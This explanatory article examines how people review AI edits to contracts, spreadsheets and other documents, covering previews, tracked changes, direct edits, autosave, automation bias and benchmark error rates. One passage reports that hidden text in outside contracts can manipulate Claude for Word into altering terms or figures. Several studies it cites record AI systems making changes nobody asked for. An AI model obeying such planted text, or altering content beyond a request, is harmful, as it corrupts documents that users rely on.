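# Human review and saving of AI edits to documents

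## How AI edits documents and what it means to approve a change

In human review of AI edits, a person inspects an AI system's change to a document, such as a contract, report, clinical note or spreadsheet, and decides whether to keep it. In some products, the change appears as a proposed edit, which doesn't affect the text until the user accepts it. In others, the AI system makes a direct edit, which changes the document immediately but can be undone by the user. In both cases, review protects the document only if the person inspects the change.

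Changing existing text is one of the main uses of language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about a million messages from consumer accounts. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and in about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked for changes to text they had supplied.

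In a chat window, the user has to copy the AI's text and paste it into the file. This is tedious, but it means that no AI text gets into the document unless a person puts it there. Assistants built into word processors remove this step. Microsoft, quoted in OODAloop's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*, says that the models behind the first versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, could answer questions about a document but did badly when asked to act on it. Newer models handle multi-step edits more reliably, and Microsoft now turns on the editing features by default for subscribers to its 365 Copilot and 365 Premium plans.

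### The invoice clause

Take an invented contract between a buyer and a supplier, with this payment clause:

"The buyer shall pay within 45 days of acceptance, on receipt of a compliant invoice."

A user asks an AI system to make it 30 days. The new clause is:

"The buyer shall pay within 30 days of acceptance."

The number is right. The invoice condition has gone, though nobody asked for that, and the buyer now owes the money thirty days after accepting the goods even if the supplier has sent a defective invoice or none at all. ("Acceptance" in the clause means the buyer's acceptance of the goods. It has nothing to do with accepting an edit.)

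This mistake is easy to miss because the new sentence reads well. It is grammatical and shorter, and it could appear in a real contract. To notice the loss, a reader needs the old sentence or a good memory of it.

### How the edit gets into the file

A language model takes in text and generates text. To edit a document, software sends the model some or all of the document together with the user's instruction, and the model returns an output. That output is not yet a file, so a second, ordinary program has to turn it into one. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, call the arrangement between the two an "edit interface" and write it as

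ŷ = R(x, o)

where x is the original file, o is the model's output, R is the fixed program that applies it, and ŷ is the edited file. They work on computer code, but the definition fits a contract just as well.

The simplest interface is the whole-file rewrite, in which the model outputs the complete new document and R passes it along untouched. To change 45 to 30 in a forty-page contract, the model generates all forty pages again and could introduce an error in any sentence the user wanted left alone. *Reviser* (2026) compares, at small scale, a model that rewrites with one that makes local edits, using the same training data and model size. On requests to make a sentence more neutral, the rewriter changed words it should have kept. At 100 million parameters, it scored 49.0 and the editing model 66.5 on SARI, a measure that gives credit for keeping the right words as well as for adding and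 deleting the right ones. Returning the input unchanged scored higher than both, at 69.1. The rewriter was better than the editing model at correcting grammar. These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are little guide to how often commercial products make errors, but any model that regenerates text can change it by mistake.

The alternative is search-and-replace, in which the model returns pairs of old and new passages, and R finds each old passage in the file and replaces it with the new one. Text outside the pairs stays the same because the model doesn't rewrite it. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, which developers use to let the company's Claude models edit files, has a command that works this way. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces. In experiments by Tao and colleagues with diffusion models (which fill in masked text instead of writing from left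 to right), search-and-replace produced working code for 23.3% of requests and whole-file rewriting for 11.4%, though the two systems had somewhat different training.

The safest edit to the payment clause would replace "45 days" with "30 days", because an edit that narrow cannot lose the invoice condition. But if "45 days" also appears in the notice period for termination, which one changes depends on how the software was written. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) ran 97 edits, all of them correct as specified, through search-and-replace software in the style of the coding assistant Aider. Eleven came out wrong, all because the search text occurred more than once and the software changed the first match. This sort of repetition is common in prose.

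Anthropic advises developers to count the matches first and, if there are several, to return an error requesting more context from the model. This prevents the edit from landing in the wrong clause, but it also makes the old passage longer, perhaps as long as the whole payment sentence. The model must then retype that sentence and can drop the invoice condition in the process. Tao and colleagues measured a similar effect in code. A model given exactly the right regions to fill in got 25.4% of multi-part edits right. When they made each region one line wider, so that the model also had to reproduce correct code next to the change, its success rate fell to 7.7%.

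Office files complicate review because they contain objects with properties as well as text. In a Word document, a heading feeds the table of contents, a list renumbers itself, and a field updates. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that types bullet characters in front of some lines without creating a list. The page looks right, but Word does not treat those lines as a list when someone edits them later. So someone who reads the visible page carefully may still approve something other than what the user requested.

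### Four acts: generating, accepting, saving, signing

People say "approve" loosely, and it can refer to any of several moments in the life of an edit.

*Generating* an edit produces candidate text. By itself it commits nobody to anything.

*Accepting* an edit makes it part of the document's text. The review step exists so that users can decide whether to do this. A user may accept one change after reading it, or a hundred with one click.

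*Saving* writes the current state of the document to storage, and it is independent of acceptance. A saved Word file can still contain tracked changes, which are insertions and deletions that carry an author and a date until somebody accepts or rejects them. A user who accepts an edit in a file on a local disk and then closes the file without saving loses the accepted edit.

*Sending or signing* puts the text in front of other people who will rely on it. For a contract, this is the act with legal weight, and the law ties it to an intent that saving a file does not require. The U.S. Code (15 U.S.C. § 7006) defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record or adopts "with the intent to sign the record".

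In the invoice example, an AI system generates the shorter clause, the user accepts it, the word processor saves it, and the buyer and supplier sign. Before they sign, restoring the missing words takes a few seconds. Afterwards, the buyer will generally need the supplier's agreement to restore them, and the supplier has little reason to give it.

Software often combines accepting an edit with saving it. In Anthropic's documentation, a short sample function checks that the text to be replaced appears exactly once, replaces it and writes the file. No person reviews the edit before it is saved unless the developer adds that step. An earlier version of the tool had a command for undoing an edit, but Anthropic removed it in April 2025. The old text can now be recovered only if the application made a copy, as Anthropic recommends.

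### Saving without deciding

For decades the save command also served as a crude review step, though nobody designed it as a safeguard against bad edits. The stored file stayed the same until a person chose to replace it, so a user who disliked an hour's changes could close the document without saving and still have the old version.

Cloud editors ended that by saving automatically. According to Microsoft's *What is AutoSave?*, Word, Excel and PowerPoint save every few seconds, and the feature is on by default for files in OneDrive and SharePoint, the company's cloud storage services. Google Docs has no Save command at all, according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *Versions and Version History*. In August 2025 Microsoft extended automatic saving to documents that do not yet have a name. According to *Save new files automatically to the cloud in Word for Windows* (Munoz, 2025), a new Word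 document goes to the cloud from the start, and pressing Save lets the user change its name or location. Word still asks whether to keep or discard the document, but only if the user closes it before doing this.

Microsoft knew that people had relied on files staying unchanged until they chose to save. Its guide for administrators, *What you should know about AutoSave*, warns about users who try out hypothetical changes to a budget and plan to close the file without saving, because AutoSave will already have saved the changes. Similarly, if someone opens last quarter's earnings report as a starting point for this quarter's and edits it before making a copy, the changes go into both files. The guide suggests turning AutoSave off while making such edits, copying the file first, or restoring the earlier version afterwards. People can still work the old way, since AutoSave does not work on local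 files and both users and administrators can turn it off by default.

According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot makes direct changes to the document, although it tracks them if the user has turned on Track Changes and shows a preview first in some shared files. If AutoSave is on and there is no tracking or preview, a shortened payment clause can be saved to the file, and appear on the screens of colleagues who have the file open, before the user has finished reading the clause.

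The decision that used to sit in the save command has to happen somewhere else, and there are only a few candidates. One is version history, the list of earlier states that cloud editors keep. It is a real protection for someone who already suspects a problem, because it preserves the old clause and often the name of whoever changed it. But it does nothing to make anyone suspect. It also has gaps. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* notes that the service may merge revisions, that people without permission to edit a file cannot see its history, and that a file's owner can delete the history for good. (Giving a version a name prevents merging, for up to 40 versions of a document.)

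Signing a document could also count as approving the changes in it, and people take signatures seriously. But a signature comes late and covers everything at once. Someone signing forty pages has no particular reason to stop at the payment clause, and a clean final copy doesn't show that an AI system rewrote that clause.

Of the three, acceptance offers the best chance to catch the missing invoice condition, but it is also the easiest to do without thinking. The change is still small and recent at that point, and the person who asked for it remembers what they asked for.

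### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, without checking enough. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study from that research, in which 75% of pilots followed a faulty automated checklist and shut down the engine that was not on fire. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down that engine.

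In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that people make when using automated systems, based on what the system did. A commission error happens when people follow an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

Both errors can occur in the invoice clause, even with a single click on Accept. The user makes a commission error if they see the words "on receipt of a compliant invoice" struck through, assume that the AI system had some reason for removing them, and accept the change. They make an omission error if the AI system reports "I've changed the payment period to 30 days" without mentioning the invoice, and they accept without comparing the clauses. It is also an omission error to miss a later clause that still charges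 interest from the 46th day, on the assumption that the software would have pointed it out.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the system's output, and they would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. For a document, that evidence is usually the old text. A reviewer who sees both clauses side by side and approves a wrong change without scrutiny may be showing automation bias. But if the reviewer receives only the new clause and cannot recover the old one, they lack the information to judge the change, and telling them to pay more attention will not help.

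A language model that drafts contracts is very different from the cockpit automation of the 1990s. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

If the user accepts the shortened clause without noticing what was removed, the contract has the same wording it would have had if nobody had reviewed the edit. The only difference is that a person has approved it. What does that approval add, and when does it fail?

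## Preview, tracked change or direct edit: where the person decides

Approval is most useful before anyone has read or relied on the new text, and products differ in how early they request it. They can hold a proposed edit in a preview until the user confirms it, write it into the file as a tracked change, or replace the old text immediately and leave the user to undo it.

Suppose the user who asked for a 30-day payment period gets back the clause without its invoice condition, and a phone call then interrupts them. The file's contents at the end of the call, and who has read them by then, depend on whether the software uses a preview, a tracked change or a direct edit.

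### A preview that the user must confirm

A preview shows the model's output without changing the document. The user types the request, the model generates a new clause, and the software displays it and waits for the user's decision. The stored contract still has the 45-day clause with its invoice condition, however often the editor saves during the phone call. If the user confirms, the software puts the new clause into the document and the next automatic save stores it.

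Copilot works this way in some shared Word documents. It shows its suggested changes in the chat pane, and according to Microsoft, the user must review and confirm them before Copilot applies any. Microsoft's stated reason for the preview is to prevent accidental disclosure. Copilot can draw on a user's emails, files and meetings through a component called Work IQ, so it could put a figure from a private email into a document that a client has open. A user who checks the preview only for confidential figures could still miss the invoice condition.

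According to Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs*, the company's AI assistant, Gemini, previews its suggested edits directly in the document, where the user can accept one, accept all or reject all. The edits look as if they are already in the shared file, but Google (2026) said when it announced the new version in April that only the user can see them until the user approves them. In Google Docs' older suggesting mode, collaborators can see a person's suggestions while they are pending.

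When a proposed edit is private, collaborators cannot check it before it enters the document. In July Google (2026) added a way to have Gemini revise a document in response to comments. Google's example is rewriting an introduction to address feedback from a colleague called Roberta. The user reviews and approves the rewrite, but Roberta, who knows best what she meant, sees it only once it is in the document.

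With a preview, the old text stays if the user does nothing. This is the main advantage of a preview, because the contract keeps its invoice condition even if a phone call interrupts the user. But the contract also keeps its 45-day payment period, and a user who remembers asking for 30 days may send it thinking the change was made.

A preview can also become outdated. If a colleague rewrites the payment clause during the call, the software has to apply a change written for the old clause to the new one. A search-and-replace edit will fail because the old passage is gone. Software that replaces the whole paragraph could overwrite the colleague's work, even though the user approved exactly what the preview showed.

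### A tracked change in the file

A tracked change goes into the document at once, but the old words stay there too. A Word file surrounds deleted text with one kind of marker and inserted text with another, so the saved contract holds both versions of the payment clause. Anyone who opens it with the markup showing sees "on receipt of a compliant invoice" struck through. Accepting the deletion removes those words for good, and rejecting it restores them as ordinary text.

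Claude for Word, an add-in that brings Anthropic's model into the word processor, has a tracked-changes mode that the user can turn on. Anthropic says each edit made in this mode appears as a revision that the user can accept or reject in Word's review pane. The add-in can also go through a document's comments one by one, editing the passage attached to each comment and replying in the thread with a note on what it did.

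Such a note gives colleagues more information than the change alone. However, the same system writes both the note and the edit, so the note can also omit the invoice condition that the edit dropped.

If the user does nothing, the change can stay pending for as long as the file exists, and someone else may end up deciding on it. Any colleague with editing rights can accept the change, including one who never saw the original request and assumes that whoever made it checked the result. The file can also go to the supplier with the change unresolved. The supplier then sees that the buyer has apparently struck out its own invoice condition, and may be happy to agree. Word can also hide the markup without removing it, so that a pending deletion looks like a finished one.

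Microsoft's legal tools show a preview before inserting a tracked change. Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)* describes how Copilot proposes redlines (marked-up changes), which the user can accept or dismiss. The "Accept" button's label is confusing because clicking it only inserts a tracked change, which somebody then has to accept again in Word's review pane.

With two clicks, there are two chances to notice the missing condition, perhaps by two different people. But each person also has a reason to check less carefully. The lawyer who made the request knows the change will still be pending, and the colleague who resolves it knows the lawyer has already let it through. After a full contract review, an Accept All button inserts every suggestion at once.

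In an October post reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Microsoft reports that more than 1,800 users had generated nearly 100,000 edits since April and kept roughly seven in ten. This is some evidence that users were not clicking Accept every time. It doesn't show whether they chose well, because Microsoft does not report how many of the kept edits were wrong or how many of the dismissed ones were right.

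The post also reports that the edits scored above 90% for fluency, 95% for conciseness and 85% for relevance in internal evaluations. The shortened payment clause would probably score well on all three.

### A direct edit that the user can undo

With a direct edit, the new clause replaces the old one as soon as the software applies the model's output. If automatic saving is on, colleagues soon see a 30-day clause in ordinary type, with no sign that the period used to be longer. If the user does nothing, the edit stands, whether they read and approved the clause or were away on the phone.

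Direct editing is now the normal way to use Copilot in Word. In a February roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) described it as the default chat experience, planned for general release in March, and promised that users could review and reverse every change. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*, Copilot opens with Edit mode on.

Undo works well when the user checks the clause immediately. Word keeps a list of the actions in the current session, reverses the latest first, and discards the list when the document is closed. A user who writes two paragraphs elsewhere before noticing the change to the payment clause has to undo those paragraphs before reversing it.

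After that, the old clause exists only in version history or in somebody's copy. Restoring a whole earlier version also removes everything written since, so it is usually better to open the old version and copy the clause across.

A direct edit can delete comments as well as text. Microsoft warns that if Copilot changes a paragraph with a comment attached, it may delete the comment. If someone in finance had written beside the payment clause, "Keep the invoice wording, the auditors asked for it," one edit could remove both the wording and the only note explaining why it mattered.

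Microsoft gives users more help with direct edits in Excel. Its posts in Releasebot describe an option to see a plan first, listing the ranges, worksheets, formulas and assumptions Copilot intends to change. After the edit, the chat response links to the places that changed, and Excel's Show Changes pane labels Copilot's edits. Copilot can also reverse one edit without affecting the rest of the workbook, whereas ordinary undo starts with the most recent change. Correcting a cell doesn't update copies outside the workbook, such as a wrong total that a manager has already copied into a presentation.

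Word users can select "Chat only" to have Copilot answer without editing the document. This setting may be easy to lose track of. Office Watch, a site that covers Microsoft's Office programs, turned direct editing off by closing a pen icon in the Copilot window, then found no way to turn it back on except by closing and reopening the document. The current mode matters because many requests are ambiguous. For example, "Could this clause be shorter?" may be a question about the contract or an instruction to change it.

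### What Copilot in Word does now

Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether Copilot can turn on Track Changes. The support page for editing with Copilot lists the inability to turn the feature on or off as a limitation. But in April, Hendrich (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Copilot in Word* that users could now turn on Track Changes from Copilot, at that point only in a Windows preview. In a June notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release of this capability on Windows and Mac to be complete by early July.

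The announcements are a better guide than the support page, which is undated and still describes the editing feature as rolling out. The page also says Copilot cannot add comments, another claim that both announcements contradict. So a user of desktop Word with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence should now be able to write "Turn on Track Changes and make the payment period 30 days" and get a tracked change. Hendrich described support for Word on the web as "coming soon", and the June notice does not include it.

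Copilot may not track its edits by default. The June notice calls changes "visible by default", but it also presents Track Changes as an option users can turn on. Someone who wants a record of the old clause should turn it on or ask for it.

Neither announcement says Copilot can accept or reject tracked changes, so the support page is probably still right that it cannot. A person has to make that decision, but Copilot can inform it. One of Hendrich's sample prompts asks Copilot to summarize all the unresolved changes at the top of the document. A reviewer in a hurry may read only the summary.

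Microsoft's two help pages also differ on when a preview appears. Microsoft promises a preview on one page when Copilot uses Work IQ in a shared document, but on the other, the welcome page, it promises one for shared documents without mentioning Work IQ. The difference may not matter to people with an organisational Copilot licence, because Microsoft says Copilot uses Work IQ when it edits in Word. People whose subscription does not include Work IQ may not get a preview.

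So the same program can handle the same request quite differently. A company lawyer with a commercial licence opens the contract in desktop Word, where Microsoft's legal tools are on by default and Copilot detects that the document is a contract. Copilot shows the lawyer a proposal and then makes a tracked change. A self-employed consultant with a Microsoft 365 Premium subscription opens the same contract from a private folder, with Track Changes off, and Copilot edits the text directly. The consultant is also less likely to have a colleague who will read the contract before it goes out.

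### Arguments for asking first

Long before language models could edit documents, researchers argued about how much software should do unprompted. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated this at two conferences and published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*.

Shneiderman defended interfaces in which users see the objects they are working on, act on them in small steps and can reverse each step. Users can then predict what an action will do, and they feel responsible for the result. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf, because people had more information and more tasks than they could manage by hand. She agreed that users had to be able to understand and control their agents, and both thought an agent would need a good conventional interface around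 it.

Shneiderman's concern about predictability applies strongly to AI edits. A user who types "30" over "45" knows what will change, but an AI system asked to make the same edit may replace only the number or rewrite the whole sentence.

The instruction behind an edit may not come from the user. Anthropic warns that contracts and templates from outside can contain hidden text that manipulates Claude for Word into changing contract terms or financial figures. The add-in asks for confirmation before operations that Anthropic considers risky. A preview partly makes up for this unpredictability by showing the user the result before it takes effect.

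But the control Shneiderman valued came from taking small steps and watching each one. A user who approves sixty changes with one click has hardly more control than one who finds them already in the file. Reading all sixty properly may take as long as making them, in which case the user has delegated very little.

Maes suggested a compromise in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). Her agents estimated their confidence in each action, and the user set two thresholds. If the confidence was above the higher threshold, the agent acted on its own. If it was between the two, the agent made a suggestion and waited. This works only if confidence is low when an error is likely, and a model can drop an invoice condition without reporting low confidence.

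In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described interfaces in which either the person or the software may take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on the estimate and on how harmful a wrong guess would be.

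Several of Horvitz's twelve principles apply easily to documents. Software should ask the user a question to resolve an important uncertainty. It should limit the disruption from bad guesses by making them easy to reject and withdrawing offers the user ignores. Under uncertainty, it should do less, but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not determine a meeting's time, it could still show the user the relevant part of the calendar.

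An AI editor that followed Horvitz's principles would change only the number in the payment clause. If "45 days" appeared in two clauses, it would ask which one the user meant. This question is better than "Apply changes?" because the user has to think about the contract to answer it. But software can ask only about uncertainties it has detected, and the request for 30 days was clear. The model interpreted the request correctly and then made a mistake in carrying it out, so Horvitz's principles would not lead it to ask a question.

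Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Horvitz and colleagues, 2019) drew on two decades of design advice. Two of its 18 guidelines apply directly to editing: people should be able to dismiss an unwanted AI service easily, and to edit, refine or recover easily when the system is wrong.

The researchers had 49 design practitioners look for places where 20 popular products followed or broke the guidelines. This is good evidence that designers can recognise and use the guidelines, but it does not show whether users let fewer errors through when a product follows them.

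In the payment clause, the new number is right but the deletion is wrong, so the user has to notice the deletion and reject it while keeping the number. If the preview offers the whole clause as a single change, the user has to accept both, reject both or retype something. Word-level tracked changes are better here because the user can accept "30" and reject the deletion of the invoice condition.

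Another argument for asking first is that writers want the text to remain theirs. Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, had 18 people write on mobile phones with two kinds of AI help. One offered a list of phrases to choose from, and the other kept adding words to the text while the writer steered. Participants felt like the authors when they chose from suggestions, and less so when the AI system added text continuously.

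The AI Ghostwriter Effect, a 2024 paper by Draxler, Werner and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. In two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, people felt more ownership of a text the more influence they had over it.

However, people can feel like the author of a text without checking it. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, writers who chose from suggestions wrote less actively, while those who received continuous text did more editing. The study was small and looked at people writing new text, so its findings may not hold for lawyers reviewing changes to a contract. Still, they give some reason to doubt that users who feel in charge of a document have read it more carefully.

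The argument from collaborators seems to me the strongest of these, at least for shared files.

A direct edit shows colleagues text that the person who requested it may not have read. While the user is on the phone, someone in finance could copy the 30-day term into a cash forecast, and undoing the edit later would not correct the forecast. A preview prevents this, but it also hides the edit from people who might spot the mistake, such as the colleague who wrote the invoice condition. A private preview is therefore the better protection against a leaked figure, while a tracked change that colleagues can see may be better protection against a bad clause.

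### Arguments for acting first

Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, made the classic case against confirmation in *The Humane Interface* (2000). When asked whether they really want to delete a file, users almost always answer yes, so they soon learn to delete and confirm in one movement. When they delete the wrong file, they confirm out of habit before thinking about the question. Raskin concluded that software should let people undo their actions instead.

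His son Aza Raskin, also an interface designer, made this a rule in the title of a 2007 article, *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo*. A warning interrupts everyone, including the great majority who are doing what they intended, whereas only people who want to reverse an action have to use undo.

During the beta period, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* said Claude would warn users before overwriting existing content. Most edits to a finished contract overwrite something, so a user who saw the warning each time would have good reason to stop reading it. Anthropic's current page instead describes confirmation for risky operations, which should be less frequent.

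Applying edits before the user approves them also has practical advantages. A user building a report in twenty steps does not want to confirm each one. Some edits are hard to judge before the software applies them, because a change in wording can push a table onto the next page or alter the numbering. In a first draft that nobody else can open, a bad paragraph does little harm before the writer deletes it.

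However, people do not dismiss every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The strength of habit therefore varies, and it appears to depend on the kind of warning and its design. Unlike these warnings, an Accept button on a contract edit usually doesn't point to a specific danger.

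Raskin's argument also depends on the answer being nearly always the same, as it is with file deletion. Users of Microsoft's legal tools dismissed about three suggestions in ten, so someone who accepted everything would often end up with text they didn't want, and would have a reason to keep reading. That reason gets weaker as models improve. If 99 edits in 100 are good, Accept is almost always the right answer, and users could easily form the habit Raskin described before they encounter a bad edit.

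Undo has a different weakness in that somebody has to notice the error. In Raskin's example, the person who deletes the wrong file often realises it within seconds, because they know which file they meant to delete. But the user who asked for 30 days sees "30 days" in the clause and has no reason to press Ctrl+Z. A preview or a tracked change can at least show them the deleted words, though they may still accept the edit without reading it.

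Undo also works only on the user's own files. Once the buyer has sent the contract to the supplier, restoring an earlier version changes only the buyer's copy. Some email programs can briefly hold a message back so that the sender can cancel it. Gmail can do this for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough to notice a wrong address but much too short to reread a forty-page contract. If the buyer finds the mistake before anyone has signed, sending a corrected draft with an explanation may still be enough.

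Tracked changes partly resolve the dispute. The AI system can edit without interrupting the user with a dialog, and the old wording stays in the file until someone reviews the change. However, tracked changes don't require anyone to review them at any particular point. Sending the document is a good time to require it, because undo no longer works afterwards and people send a contract far less often than they edit one. People would soon click through a bare "Send anyway?" out of habit too. A list of the pending deletions, including "on receipt of a compliant invoice", would give the sender specific wording to check.

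## What AI edits get wrong

The value of reviewing AI edits depends on how many are wrong and whether a reader can spot the errors. Error rates have fallen quickly, so the newest measurements matter most.

### People and machines on the same Word tasks

In November, Park and colleagues published results for eight AI systems and three people on the same 642 Word tasks. Most tasks (546) needed one edit, such as making a word bold. The other 96 combined several, such as inserting a column chart under a heading and then labelling its columns. The people first worked from memory and Word's menus, and could then try again with help from the web or a chatbot, provided they made the edit themselves. A program opened each finished document in Word and compared its properties with those of a correct version.

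The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, did slightly better than the average person on single edits and much better on combined ones.

| Tasks passed (%) | Single edits | Combined edits | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 87.5 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Best human participant | 90.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| Average of three people | 85.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6), second-best system | 67.6 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
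| Mini Agent (MiniMax M3), weakest system | 47.3 | 29.2 | 44.5 |

This undermines a common argument for review, that people must check AI edits because machines edit worse than people do. The argument still holds for the other seven systems but not for Opus 5, and a policy based on it will look weaker with each new model.

Even the best system, Opus 5, failed 83 tasks. In 24 of them it delivered no document, which a user would notice immediately. The other 59 were valid Word files with something wrong in them, about one in ten of the documents it delivered. Some of those may have been acceptable, because the checking program is strict. When Park and colleagues compared it with human judges on a sample of AI-edited documents, the program rejected 16.8% of those that most judges passed and accepted only 5 of the 91 that most judges failed.

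A reviewer can be useful without being a better editor than the AI. Seeing that a chart has no labels is easier than adding them, and the person who made the request knows what they meant. But the kind of mistake people make when editing is not encouraging. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems and nine people on restoring the formatting of a single object, such as a table or a header, in real documents from the web. Some instructions listed every change, some named another object to copy, and some left the editor to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document.

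The best system, which used an older Claude model, passed 60.2% of these tasks, while the people passed 42.5%. But the people got slightly more of the individual settings right (76.9% against 76.4%). They usually made each change correctly but forgot some, and one omission failed the task. Review depends heavily on noticing omissions, so people who miss them in their own work may well miss them in an AI system's.

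Neither test does much to check wording. A system could pass all 642 of Park and colleagues' tasks and still drop the invoice condition when it rewrites a payment clause. The documents in those tasks also contained little beyond what each task needed, so there was little else to damage. Only 5 of the 59 documents Opus 5 got wrong had a change in the wrong place or one that nobody requested. Real documents contain more that an edit could damage. In Ding and colleagues' test, the best system altered something outside its target in about a tenth of the tasks where it had to work out the formatting itself.

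### Changing too little and changing too much

Suppose a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of the approved 20,075,477 because somebody swapped two digits. The user asks an AI system to correct the total and update the meeting slides. The AI has to correct the workbook, the chart in the slides and any conclusions that depend on the total, without changing the raw records.

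*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) uses this task to define two opposite errors. Under-editing is making fewer changes than the request requires, such as correcting the workbook but leaving the old number in the slides. Over-editing is making changes the user did not ask for, such as correcting everything but also rewriting the raw records. The two can occur together, so telling an AI system to change less does not fully solve the problem.

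Wu and Wu gave 170 tasks to three products, OpenAI's Codex and the Chinese assistants WorkBuddy and Doubao, and checked the required updates separately from the content that had to stay the same. On the 50 easy tasks, each a small change to one file, Codex made every requested change but met the full requirements in only 42. In the other eight, all spreadsheets, a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible.

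Making a hidden worksheet visible may be harmless, and Wu and Wu do not claim that it made the workbooks unusable. But if the sheet held salaries or a supplier's costs, revealing it would matter far more than the cell the user wanted to change. This sort of error is hard to see in an average score. Codex averaged 98.4 out of 100 on the easy tasks, because the scoring deducted only ten points for an unwanted change.

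The 70 medium tasks were business edits in which a change could affect several parts of a file, or a pair of linked files. Codex fully passed 44, WorkBuddy 37 and Doubao 35. Of WorkBuddy's 33 failures, 11 had only missing or wrong updates, 8 had only damage to protected content, and 14 had both. Missing or wrong updates were therefore at least as common as damage to protected content. Missing updates are hard to catch in review because a reviewer who examines every change the AI system made can still overlook one it should have made elsewhere.

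No product fully passed any of the 50 hard tasks. Each task involved a workbook of at least 160,000 rows, a presentation of more than 110 slides, a Word document of at least 86 pages, and evidence of which changes someone had approved. The products usually delivered all three files, but their average scores were between 43 and 52 out of 100.

A score of zero passes sounds worse than it is, because failing any one check fails the whole task. The checker also makes mistakes. On a medium task, Codex put the exact electricity figure in a chart, and the checker rejected it because the reference answer had been rounded and was 23 megawatt-hours higher. In another case, the checker rejected a slide note explaining that four cancelled flights were excluded from a calculation, because the note lacked a Chinese phrase the checker required. Wu and Wu have not had people independently judge the outputs,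 so some of the rejected files may be usable. But strictness about protected content cannot explain all the failures on hard tasks, because none of the delivered files passed every check on the required updates either.

Two of WorkBuddy's failures show what the scores mean in practice. One is nearly identical to the example of the payment clause with the missing invoice condition. The task was to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance. WorkBuddy made the change in a paragraph and a table but left out the requirement for a compliant invoice in both.

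In the other test, WorkBuddy produced the correct figures in a spreadsheet, but some of them no longer updated when the source data changed. According to the person who ran it, WorkBuddy had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant.

It is hard to say how much over-editing there is in ordinary prose, because people disagree about the smallest change that would have been enough. Computer code makes this easier to measure. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 working programs and put one or two small bugs in each, so that they knew the smallest repair. They then calculated the excess in each working repair as

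E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the program with the bug, G is the smallest repair and M is the model's repair. The distance d counts the words and symbols that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. A model that makes only the necessary change scores zero.

The average excess across the leading models was 0.195, or nearly a fifth of the program. One bug needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to guard against problems nobody had mentioned. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests, so a developer would have to read the change to see the difference, and would then have 60 new lines to understand. Three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the one with the smaller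 excess 95% of the time.

When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of repairs that worked rose by 2.3 percentage points. A similar instruction seems worth trying when requesting contract edits, although the experiment tested only code. It would not help with under-editing, and could make it worse by leading the model to leave a related clause unchanged.

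### Long jobs and repeated edits

Errors become more common as jobs get longer. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 210 tasks in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, from single edits to jobs that drew on several documents. The best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in Codex with extra instructions for handling documents, passed 67.1% of them. Averaged across the different software it ran in, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits but only 23.7% of the jobs involving several documents.

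Across all the systems, Excel's pass rate went from the highest of the four formats on single edits to the lowest on long jobs within one document, at 5.8%. PDFs had the highest pass rate on those long jobs, at 23.3%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the parts of a file depend on each other. A mistake on one PDF page usually stays there, whereas a wrong cell reference can spread through a workbook. Their checker seems fairly reliable, as it agreed with a human judge on 122 of 128 results, and its errors were three wrong passes and three wrong failures.

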